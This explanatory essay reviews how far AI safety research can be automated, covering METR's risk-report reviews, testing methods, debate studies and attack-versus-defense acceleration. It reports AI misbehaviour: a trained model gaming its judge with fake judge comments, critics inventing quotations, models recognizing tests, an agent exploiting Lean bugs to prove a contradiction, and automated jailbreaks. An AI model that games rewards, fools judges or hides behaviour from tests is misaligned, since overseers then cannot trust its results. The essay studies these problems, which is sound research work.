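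METR therefore largely accepted the 2025 verdict while doubting some of the evidence for it. A verdict is weak evidence about risk if the same evaluations would have produced it for a riskier model. Capabilities are easier to measure, so limited capabilities are a sensible reason for reassurance, but this reason weakens as models become more capable.

In October 2026, METR reviewed the August report's case about misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes but kept its conclusions. METR did not test the models for the review, so the review is best understood as an expert opinion on Anthropic's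 evidence.

More access doesn't necessarily make the answer clear. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't fully check METR's reasoning.

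Experts can also agree on a risk but disagree about what the evidence supports. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating of the risk from automated research as very low.

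Cotra writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is also a poor test. A model with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year will avoid one 99 percent of the time, and a model with a 20 percent chance will avoid one 80 percent of the time, so a safe year is only weak evidence that the risk is 1 percent rather than 20 percent. Weather forecasters can check thousands of forecasts against what happened, but there are few frontier models to learn from, and even one catastrophe would be unacceptable.

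### How well people judge research

Carlsmith is more hopeful about human judgment. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a measurement improved, as in the ten-failures study. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, which explanation fits the results and what to try next. They can evaluate conceptual research, which includes much of philosophy, only by thinking and arguing about it.

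The categories depend on how work is evaluated, so an original idea can still belong to normal science. Carlsmith's example is Einstein's theory of relativity, a great conceptual advance that other physicists could test with mathematics and experiments.

Carlsmith argues that people have a good record of judging normal science, because experiments and formal reasoning help them find their mistakes. Much alignment research is normal science. In one study, researchers trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models also became misaligned in other ways. Others can repeat such an experiment, vary it and test rival explanations. AI researchers can also do this faster than most scientists, since they can run many copies of a model and inspect or change its internal activity.

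Bowkis and colleagues would call many of the judgments in this research fuzzy, and Carlsmith agrees that they are harder than checking a number. They disagree about how reliably people make these judgments. Physics is an encouraging precedent, but Bowkis and colleagues point to psychology, where researchers can run experiments and still often fail to correct their errors. There is also reason for caution within AI research, where some interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. Carlsmith also notes that people already disagree about which alignment research is good.

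Carlsmith's case is weakest for the final verdict on safety. Carlsmith concedes that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk, and describes people's record in conceptual research as fairly weak. Carlsmith proposes first building an AI that is as good at alignment research as the best human experts, which could then help with harder conceptual problems. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building it will mostly take empirical work, and that people can do the necessary conceptual work without much help from AI. But people would have to decide whether to trust that system before they could rely on its help, so they can't leave the first difficult verdict to it.

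### Gradual automation

Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, makes a similar case from experience at Anthropic. Over 2025, Claude came to write almost all of the research code on Leike's team and do most of the transcript reading. Leike expects AI systems to become researchers through many small improvements like these, which would give people time to adapt their safeguards. The first AI to do alignment research as well as people would also produce work that human experts could still understand.

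Leike points out that researchers can measure progress on weak-to-strong training by the performance gap recovered, on the behavior of released models by automated audits, and on the safeguards around those models by automated attacks. Anthropic's models became much better aligned in the second half of 2025 according to the automated audits, which Leike considers a very imperfect measure but the best available.

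Leike acknowledges that his team spent much of 2025 on methods for supervising hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. If future models act in ways that people can't understand, improving them will be like optimizing for a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. His optimism depends on people being able to automate a great deal before they solve this problem. Research taste, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running, takes up only a small share of the team's time. Agents with poor taste could try many more ideas, filter the results and repeat the most interesting experiments.

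In response to the essay, a critic argued that research involves fuzzy judgments throughout, even in choosing what to plot, so reviewers can't isolate and check each one. The critic added that if closely related models do most of the research, no independent group will correct the errors they share. Leike agreed that shared errors are a real concern, but expects people to keep reviewing the important results for some time and thinks most of the small judgments don't matter much.

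The time a judgment takes is a poor guide to its importance. A team may spend months on experiments and an afternoon deciding whether the results justify a release, and a mistake in that decision could outweigh all the time that automation saved. Repeating an experiment helps only with some errors. If the agents that repeat it share a mistaken assumption with the agent that designed it, they may confirm the wrong result every time.

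Progress may also be less gradual than Leike expects. One limitation Anthropic lists in its risk report is that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Even gradual progress could be fast. Leike warns that automated research may speed up AI progress so much that little time remains to work out how to align much more capable systems.

Both sides accept that research contains many fuzzy judgments and that some of them matter. Neither Leike nor Bowkis and colleagues report how many judgments in a typical project would change its conclusion if made differently. If there are only a few and reviewers can identify them, people could check those and leave the rest to agents. If reviewers can't identify them, they could miss the ones that matter, even if most are harmless.

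## Building a check where none exists

Reviewers who can't tell which judgments matter need checks that don't depend on their own opinions. Software testers have long had the same problem and have found several ways to build a partial oracle. AI safety researchers have begun to borrow these methods.

### Answers that should not change

Suppose a hospital asks a language model which of two patients should receive a kidney. Nobody has an answer key, but some changes shouldn't affect the choice, such as swapping the patients' names or describing the second patient first. The requirement that the choice stay the same after such a change is called a metamorphic relation. A program can test it on thousands of invented cases and catch, for example, a model that favors whichever patient comes first.

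A model that always picks the richer patient will pass, because neither change affects who is richer. The tester can expose this model by swapping only the two incomes. But that test works only because someone has decided that income shouldn't matter. If the tester swaps the patients' ages instead, some people will want the answer to change and others won't. A program can compare the answers, but people have to decide which changes should affect them, and in doing so they make some of the value judgments they had hoped to avoid.

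Consistency tests can reveal when a model has no coherent values to check. The short driver's test for robots works only if the robot is rational. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it isn't rational, and a tester can see this without knowing which outcome is best.

The clearest measurements of what such tests can find come from a field where the relations are provably correct. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) tests equations that AI models wrote to represent business problems. A solver uses these equations to find the cheapest or most profitable plan. One test raises a company's budget. The company can still follow its old plan, so its best plan can't get worse. If the best plan's cost rises from 3,540 to 3,890, the equations must be wrong.

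These tests flagged none of the correct models, while an earlier threshold-based method flagged 54.9 percent of them. When the researchers planted errors in correct models, the tests caught 56.1 percent.

Li and Hai also proved that such tests can't detect some errors. If the equations give one product's cost in cents instead of dollars, raising that cost still moves the answer in the right direction, so changing one number at a time won't reveal the mistake. Swapping two products that should be interchangeable may reveal it, but not if both have the same error. The relations follow from theorems about optimization, and ethics has no comparable theorems, so tests of a model's values will probably miss more.

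### Planted faults

The 56.1 percent figure is a mutation score. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program and puts one small fault in each, such as "less than" in place of "greater than". The tester runs the same tests on every copy, and the mutation score is the share of faulty copies that the tests catch. It measures the quality of the tests. When the score is low, passing the tests is weak evidence that a program is correct.

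*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies the method to AI agents by planting faults in their instructions, tools, underlying model or working memory. This is expensive because an agent may behave differently on every run, so a single failure may be bad luck and each scenario has to be run many times. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point fall in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 per run, one check with 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj reports cutting such costs by a factor of 5 to 20, partly by reusing records of earlier runs.

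#### Blind tests of reviewers

Planted faults can also measure how well people review research. A 2025 research agenda proposed giving AI safety researchers faulty research, or a faulty model, without telling them what was wrong. If they missed fairly simple flaws, we shouldn't expect them to find subtle ones. The agenda's author later wrote that the experiment mostly doesn't work as designed, though a similar one might, and has largely stopped pursuing it.

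Bowkis and colleagues suggest a broader version as future work. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would look for them with help from other agents. This would show which kinds of error get past each kind of review. The closest existing results come from auditing games, in which investigators look for a fault in a model rather than a mistake in an argument.

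Planted errors could also help estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose reviewers find 18 of 20 planted errors and 9 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found about 90 percent of the real errors, so there were about 10 and about one is left. But if real errors are harder to find and the reviewers caught only 30 percent of them, the same results would mean there were about 30 and about 21 are left.

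The worse case may apply to AI-written research, because training for human approval tends to leave the errors that people don't notice. Somebody has to judge whether the planted errors resemble the real ones, and this is hardest for the kinds of error that no reviewer has ever caught.

A check can use finished research instead of invented errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the early records of a completed project that is too recent to be in their training data, then comparing the agents' work with what the researchers did. They also suggest testing non-experts on problems that experts can already judge. Both methods provide a known answer, but only for questions that people have already settled.

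### Proofs that a machine can check

A valid proof can confirm that a system is safe on every possible input, which no number of successful tests can do. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) takes its title from logicians' notation, in which Π₁ denotes claims about every case and Σ₁ denotes claims that some case exists. Provability is a claim that a proof exists, so a research loop can search for one and use Lean to check each attempt.

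Lean almost never accepts a false proof, but it has had bugs that let it do so. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Lean 4.32.1 fixed a bug in its kernel, the small program that checks proofs, after someone found it with an OpenAI model's help. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more. An OpenAI agent had used one of these to write two proofs of a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a loop that found such a bug could "prove" whatever its users asked for.

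*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a trend of researchers basing safety proposals on Lean, and soundness bugs become more serious as this happens. A second, independently written checker would reduce the danger. A little doubt would remain even with perfect software, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a system like Lean's can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

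#### Is it the right theorem?

A more common problem is a valid proof of the wrong statement. *AIProver* (2026), on translating written mathematics into Lean, has a judge decide whether the formal theorem matches the original, with no extra assumptions or missing conditions. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) considers this the part of the job that humans must keep doing.

Two people can reduce the risk by writing the formal statement separately and then proving in Lean that their versions are equivalent. This would catch a slip by one of them, but not a misunderstanding they share.

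A theorem can also state exactly what its author intended and still not apply to any real system. Suppose someone proves that an AI is safe if it never makes a mistake and always does what people want. Lean may accept the proof, but no existing AI meets the condition.

Some alignment theory already consists of theorems. Much of it concerns debate, a 2018 proposal in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person or a weaker AI judges. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) describes putting one theorem about debate into Lean, and calls it fairly simple. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives new debate rules with worst-case guarantees. The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* agenda asks researchers for more such guarantees and for proofs that some methods can't work.

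Research loops are well suited to finding such proofs, but they can't prove that the assumptions are true. Current methods assume that a person can give a clear and correct verdict on every small question, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, and only experiments with people can test that assumption.

#### Two programs that rely on formal mathematics

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is funding tools that would let large numbers of AI agents produce machine-checked proofs about software, hardware and physical systems such as power grids. The agents would search for a certificate, a compact mathematical object that guarantees some property, and a small trusted checker would verify it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the research program's plan as of May 2026, Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. Part of the research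 program is about how to combine different people's views on acceptable risk.

The program originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely, and the program focuses first on cybersecurity. Secure software would limit the harm that a misaligned AI could do, but proving that software is secure doesn't show that the AI that wrote it is aligned.

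The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to explain AI models' internal calculations well enough to predict how the models will behave in new situations, and to use those predictions in training. *Returning to ARC*, by ARC's executive director, describes two bets behind this plan. The safer bet is that everything a computer does has a good explanation. The riskier one, with less than even odds, is that people can find such explanations for neural networks without much more effort than it took to train the networks. The essay puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. ARC is hiring someone to lead the automation of its research.

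Part of this theory can already be scored automatically. In a contest that AIcrowd runs with ARC, entrants receive a neural network's weights and must predict the average activation of each neuron. They try to predict more accurately than they could by running the network on sample inputs with a comparable amount of computing. ARC has announced a prize pool of at least $100,000. A research loop could work on this problem directly, but the contest uses networks with random weights, so someone still has to test whether the winning methods work on trained networks.

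### Debate

A judge who can't find a mistake may recognize one when someone points it out. For example, if a critic claims that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can run the program on that input. Debate is meant to give judges this advantage on harder questions.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer and defended it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. For three of the five model pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. For the other two, it made no difference.

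The critic helped only when it recognized wrong answers better than the judge did and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the pairings where debate failed, the judge checked less after the critic spoke. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Where debate worked, it cut the false-pass rate by 7 to 10 points and left the false-fail rate about the same, which is the improvement a research loop needs most. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further argument added nothing measurable.

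#### Training against a critic

In a research loop, a model may also learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. The trained model learned to add comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic, and late in training nearly every answer included them. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

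The researchers then also trained the model as a critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge that an answer was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic, and no longer fell as training continued. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. Preventing the later fall is more useful than raising the peak, because people who lack the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

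The critic also tried to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, so the researchers penalized criticisms over a limit of at most 150 words. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They also acknowledge that persuasive but false arguments may be harder to recognize when a question has no checkable answer, which is when debate is most needed.

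#### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates about unfamiliar science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. After reading a debate, judges chose the correct statement 57.6 percent of the time, up from 41.3 percent. A single AI adviser who argued for one assigned answer did not improve accuracy.

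This is encouraging evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but random guessing would have been right half the time, so the judges were still unreliable. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent. But their statistical test gave a p-value of 1.0, so the rise is no evidence of a real effect.

AI judges had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that fall could be due to chance. Combining several people's votes with unequal weights raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, but no way of combining AI judges helped significantly. On panels without diversity, AI judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one when the panel discussed a case.

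### Splitting a judgment into parts

Another approach is to break a difficult judgment into smaller ones. *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (2026) found that an AI judge grades more accurately when it receives a task in smaller pieces, even with the same total compute. However, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which splitting helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The pieces showed what a conversation was about, but splitting dropped the question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

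*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested AI judges on claims with conflicting evidence and found that they often picked a side when they should have reported the conflict. Having four judges list the evidence for and against each claim before deciding corrected between 42 and 55 percent of these mistakes but created new ones. In one comparison, it removed 17 unjustified verdicts for or against a claim and added 11 false reports of conflict. The judge had mostly become more likely to report conflict, without getting better at recognizing it.

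Bowkis and colleagues have two objections to relying on such methods to conclude that an AI is safe. First, some parts of the question will still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. They accept that splitting helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true of alignment research. Second, debate combines the parts as steps in a logical argument, but the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities with correlated errors.

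A judge can miss the flaw in even a logical argument if the argument is long enough. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is wrong and neither the judge nor the honest debater knows which, checking ten steps at random has a 1 percent chance of finding it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves its guarantees only for sufficiently stable problems, which roughly means that small errors in the parts don't change the final answer. People would have to decide whether a real safety question is stable in this sense.

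Bowkis and colleagues also suggest reducing the number of parts by having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and a loop would use the accuracy of its predictions as the score to improve. But a condensed version that preserved a false conclusion could still score perfectly, so people would have to check whether the few new studies were right.

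### Coverage of possible situations

Chip designers can't test a processor in every possible state, so they list the conditions that matter, generate random tests across them, and record which combinations they have tried. Developers of self-driving cars also use this method, called coverage-driven verification. The Foretellix CTO Blog, by one of the method's originators, proposes using it for alignment.

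Suppose the testers of a medical chatbot list 20 kinds of patient, 30 complaints and 10 ways a user might put pressure on the chatbot, which makes 6,000 combinations. A benchmark of 200 examples, about the average size in the ten-failures study, could cover at most 3.3 percent of them. Measuring coverage would reveal this gap even if the chatbot passed every example, and would give a program a list of untested combinations to try next.

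Coverage measures only the conditions people thought to list. The Foretellix CTO Blog describes a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a wheelchair user trying to leave a crossing. Nobody had written a rule against this because nobody had realized that a motionless robot could be unsafe. Random tests can find such cases, but a person usually has to recognize the problem and change the specification.

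When testers keep trying new situations but find fewer and fewer faults, the system may have become safe enough, or the testers may be missing the faults that remain. A very capable AI may also have learned to behave well in tests. Coverage can't rule this out, because a model that misbehaves only when it believes nobody is testing it could pass all 6,000 combinations.

The blog suggests looking back through saved versions of the model. Its author expects strategic deception to develop gradually, so the difference between the model's behavior in obvious tests and elsewhere might be small in an earlier version and larger in later ones. This comparison would be useful evidence if deception develops slowly and testers can create situations that the model doesn't recognize as tests. The author is fairly confident that these methods can find ordinary faults, but much less confident that they can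 find deception. People would still have to decide what a lack of new faults means.

### The assurance work that remains

The essay *Automation collapse* argues that humans would still have to do the work of establishing safety if an agent invented a training method and experiments tested only the resulting model. Researchers might hope that this approach would avoid many of the difficulties above.

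If people don't understand why the agent's method should work, their confidence has to come from the experiments. They need a good reason to believe that the experiments would expose an unsafe model, even after an agent has searched for methods that pass. That reason must account for the agent, the tools it can use and the tests, so it amounts to a safety case for a complete alignment scheme. People would also have needed such a case if they had designed the scheme themselves and used AI only to fill in the details. This is why the essay says that the automated plan "collapses" into a human-written one.

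In the ten-failures study, people still had to argue that better benchmark scores meant safer models. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that agents optimizing a metric often misunderstand the intent of an alignment task, and that independent runs tend to arrive at the same strategies and fail in the same ways.

A safety case for such a plan would have to address obfuscated arguments. It would also have to address systematic human errors, because these may lead people to give the same wrong answer however the question is asked.

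Automation could still be useful despite this objection. One safety case could cover thousands of methods if they all went through the same evaluation, and according to the essay, research might then go much faster. But a longer search is more likely to find a flaw in the evaluation, so a safety case that is convincing for a hundred attempts may not be for a million.

People could avoid the collapse by checking the agents' reasoning as well as their results, but they would then have to judge unfamiliar arguments and experiments. Even evidence against a model can be hard to interpret. An agent might reword a harmless prompt thousands of times until the model misbehaved. That would prove someone could jailbreak the model, but would be weak evidence that the model had harmful aims of its own.

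The essay also recommends asking whether less automation would be enough. If a research agent can reliably create situations that expose an unsafe model, people may be able to build a simpler attacker that does only this. A narrower system would be easier to analyze and contain. It might also work with weaker models, which people could use sooner and which are less likely to be misaligned.

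## Whether research loops favor attack

The argument that research loops will speed up attacks far more than defenses is based on how easily a program can check each kind of research. Its premises are only partly true, because AI judges often misgrade harmful text and a machine can check some defensive work, such as security proofs. Even if attack research had a perfect automatic checker and defense research had none, loops might not speed up attacks far more, because the difference also depends on how much of the researchers' time goes to work that a loop can do.

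### From easier checking to faster research

Suppose a project takes people 100 days. A share *f* of that time goes to work that a program can check, and a research loop does this work *S* times faster. The rest continues at human speed. The whole project then runs

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*S*)

times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use for programs that can only partly run on many processors at once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to work done with AI, where the novel part of a task limits the speed-up.

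If *S* is 20 and *f* is 0.9, the 100 days shrink to 10 days of human work and 4.5 days of loop work, so the project runs about 6.9 times faster. If *f* is 0.5, the project takes 52.5 days and runs about 1.9 times faster. These shares are illustrative, and the table shows how the result depends on the speed of the loop.

| Speed of the loop (*S*) | Speed-up if *f* = 0.9 | Speed-up if *f* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
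| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 |

The gap is small when agents are slow and grows as they get faster, but it becomes large only if one field is almost entirely checkable. When *S* is 20, two fields with checkable shares of 0.5 and 0.3 would speed up by factors of 1.9 and 1.4, a fairly small difference.

Attack research probably has a higher share than most safety research, but the share is still below 1 because people choose the targets, confirm what the loop finds and decide how serious it is. Claude found possible flaws in Firefox faster than people could confirm them. The formula leaves out the extra work of reviewing the loop's output. If that work adds 20 days to the project in which *f* is 0.9, the speed-up falls from 6.9 to 2.9.

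Researchers might also keep working for 100 days and use the faster loop to do more. With *f* at 0.5 and *S* at 20, they could do 20 times as much checkable work in that time, but no more of the other work. For example, a defense team could run 20 times as many attacks on its designs but would have no more time to decide what the system should protect.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, makes a related distinction between how efficiently AI does a task and what share of tasks it can do. In the formula above, if *f* is 0.5 and the loop's speed is 20, doubling the speed to 40 raises the overall speed-up by less than 3 percent, while raising *f* to 0.6 raises it by 22 percent. In the economic model, unlike in this formula, extra work on automated tasks can partly make up for a shortage of human work. The model also concerns what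 AI can do, which may differ from what anyone can check.

#### Are there any real figures?

Nobody appears to have measured *f* comparably for attack research and other safety research. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), it is unclear even whether AI has raised productivity more on safety teams than on other teams.

The nearest thing to a measured speed-up is a survey in which Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports this figure but warns that it is probably too high. If it were right, the formula would imply that AI was speeding up at least three-quarters of their work, assuming the rest took as long as before. But the figure doesn't separate safety research from other research, and much of the gain may come from people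 using AI as an assistant rather than from research loops.

The share could also change quickly. The same source reports that in tests of decisions about AI research, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. If agents become reliable at choosing experiments, people may delegate some work that no program can check. However, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that success on benchmarks doesn't always make real projects faster. It also reports that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers could complete in hours or days.

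### Arguments for uneven acceleration

Lermen, who expects automation to favor capability research over alignment research, points out that a research loop can use a capability score to choose between experiments, and developers can use the same score as a reward when they train the next agent. Work that is easy to score may therefore benefit from both faster search and better research agents.

Lermen also reports that Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity during tests of its conduct and found signs that the model recognized the tests in 29 percent of transcripts, although it mentioned this in only about 1 percent. If a research loop rewarded good behavior in those tests, it would be hard to tell whether a model had improved or had become better at spotting tests.

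Alignment researchers also have to answer conceptual questions that Lermen thinks capability researchers can avoid, such as how a system should act when the people it serves give conflicting instructions. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that similar work is the main bottleneck. AI is rapidly automating the technical part of alignment research, on this view, but people still have to turn vague concerns into precise questions and decide which ones matter. AI can suggest a precise version of a concern, but Africa doubted in March 2026 that within 18 months it would be able to judge whether that version captured the right concern. If so, *f* in the formula would stay well below 1 however fast the agents became.

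The most dramatic part of Lermen's case doesn't carry over to attack research. If *C* is the ability of AI systems to do AI research, and their rate of improvement is proportional to *C*, then

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*,

and *C* grows exponentially. This happens because better research agents help build even better ones. A new jailbreak has no such effect on the agent that found it. Attack researchers would benefit from more capable agents, but so would defenders. Lermen acknowledges that Mythos is reportedly strong at both cyberattack and cyberdefense.

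The model also assumes that slow experiments, limited data and hardware shortages don't hold the research back. But Lermen's argument that one field will move faster than another doesn't depend on exponential growth.

### Arguments against it

Wen and colleagues consider human labor the main limit on alignment research, because the field has far more promising ideas than people to pursue them. If they are right, agents that cost $22 an hour could help a great deal. Wen and colleagues concluded from their weak-to-strong experiment that automating this kind of research was already practical. Leike expects many small improvements in automation to add up before anyone can automate the hardest judgments.

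Capability research may also be harder to speed up than its clear benchmarks suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers can take a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model. If they have to train a large model to find out, more agents won't help much without more computing power. By contrast, most training runs in the ten-failures study took about half an hour on one processor. Safety research on small models could therefore gain more from extra agents, provided the results carry over to large models.

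Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes two feedback loops. In one, AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. In the other, it speeds up alignment research and other safety work. The second loop could be slower and still suffice if people used what they learned to hold back the first. A faster first loop is therefore a reason for concern, but it doesn't settle whether safety research will be ready in time.

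Whether research loops favor attack may also depend on the threat. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, but they also give the example of AI that forecasts how and when someone might attempt a chemical or biological attack, which would help defenders. If forecasting is easier to automate than weapons research, defenders could gain more from automation even though neither side's work is fully checkable.

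### The imbalance before research loops

By one measure, attack research was ahead of defense research before agents began to do either. Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and privacy by whether their main contribution was an attack or a defense. Without duplicates, there were 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defense paper. The gap opened around 2016, before agents did this research, so research loops can't have caused it.

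The overall ratio of attack to defense papers depends heavily on which surveys are in the sample. Before Zhang removed duplicates, the 16 surveys together cited 787 attack papers and 563 defense papers, a ratio of 1.40. One survey of attacks on models whose internals are hidden cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers, and leaving it out lowers the ratio to 1.10. Another, on certified robustness, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers, and leaving out only that one raises the ratio to 1.92.

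Publication habits matter too. In Zhang's sample, attack papers outnumber defense papers by 2.10 to 1 in security conferences and journals, but by only 1.12 to 1 in AI venues. Three leading machine learning conferences published more defenses than attacks, with attack-to-defense ratios of 0.82 at NeurIPS, 0.84 at ICML and 0.95 at ICLR. At computer vision conferences, the ratios ranged from 4.64 to 17. Ease of checking alone would be unlikely to produce such large differences between conferences.

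Zhang also examined 21 other surveys, 15 of which allowed a comparison. Their average ratio was 2.15, but the range was wide, from about 0.3 to 5.1. All these figures count cited papers, and surveys take time to write, so they miss much recent work. Zhang therefore doesn't treat an apparent narrowing after 2022 as real. Companies may also keep their defenses secret, which would make defense research look scarcer than it is.

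A count of papers doesn't measure progress either, because ten papers may describe small variations on one attack and a single good defense may stop all of them. The count is most useful as a warning about future comparisons. If attack papers outnumber defense papers in 2028, people shouldn't attribute the whole difference to automation.

### Comparing the experiments

The automated research experiments of 2026 seem to offer more direct evidence. The table compares the attack on a screening model in *Claudini* with the two main alignment experiments.

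| | *Claudini* | Weak-to-strong | Ten failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' effort | 100 experiments per run | 800 agent-hours | About 150 methods per failure |
| Size of model | 20 billion parameters | 4 billion (0.5 billion for the teacher) | 2 to 7 billion |
| Compared with | Best of 33 published attacks | Two people tuning four methods for seven days | 30 written ideas, with no chance to revise |
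| Agents' result | 80% of attacks succeeded | 0.97 of the gap recovered | 67% of the gap closed (jailbreaks) |
| Earlier or human result | 47.5% | 0.23 | 10% (jailbreaks) |

Measured as ratios, the agents' improvements were 1.7 for attacks, 4.2 for weak-to-strong training and 6.7 for resistance to jailbreaks. These ratios don't establish that automation favors alignment, because the baselines and scales differ. The best of 33 published attacks is much harder to beat than a written idea that nobody has tested, and an attack that already succeeds 47.5 percent of the time can't improve by a factor of 4.2.

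These results don't measure speed either, which would require comparing how long people and agents take to reach the same result. In another *Claudini* experiment, the agent beat the best result from conventional tuning software in only six attempts, but no people worked on the same task. In the ten-failures study, people worked on the same problems but couldn't run experiments, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

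More fundamentally, the researchers in all three experiments chose problems that a program could score. The experiments therefore show what loops can do with the checkable part of research, but provide almost no evidence of how large that part is.

The AI Cyber Challenge came closer to a fair comparison because the same systems looked for flaws and patched them. They did almost as well at patching as at finding. But the contest was defensive and had no human teams to compare against, so it can't show how much automation sped up either task.

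Ding and colleagues found no public benchmark that measures the balance between offense and defense when agents run the whole research loop. They call the question unsettled because a system that accelerates defensive research can accelerate offensive research too. The evidence so far makes it plausible that loops will help attack-like work more than defensive work, particularly where success is a fixed output, but it doesn't support the claim that they will help it far more.

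### What could change the gap

Defenders can reuse automated attacks as tests. *Claudini* argues that every new defense should have to survive an automated attack loop before anyone takes its claims seriously. Agents could do most of the work of writing an adaptive attack for each new defense, which once took a researcher weeks, so a larger share of defense research could be checked automatically. The paper also suggests that some attack benchmarks would be more useful as environments for developing new attacks, since an agent that improves its score may invent a method that defenders can use.

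Access to models could help too. A commenter on *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* ranks computing power and model access as the top needs of automated safety work. A company can run the methods in *Claudini* on its own private models, but independent safety researchers can't unless the company gives them full access. Ding and colleagues cite an argument that restricted access makes outside evaluators miss more problems.

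More computing power mainly speeds up work that loops can already do, while better evaluations could let loops do more of the work. If new tests raised the checkable share of a field from 0.5 to 0.7, its speed-up at *S* = 20 would rise from 1.9 to 3.0. The tests would have to measure the right thing, because otherwise a loop would only reach a wrong answer sooner.

Slow feedback could widen the gap. Suppose a researcher spends one day planning an experiment that runs for nine days. An agent that plans 20 times faster shortens the ten days to 9.05, so the work speeds up by only about 10 percent. With enough computing power, the agent can run many experiments at once, but it still has to wait nine days to learn from any of them.

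Chen and colleagues think alignment may progress more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get, because some alignment failures may appear only after days of work. Attackers would face the same delay when targeting an agent that misbehaved only after several days. But they could stop at the first success, while defenders would have to keep running long tests to show that the failure had become rare.

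### An experiment that would measure it

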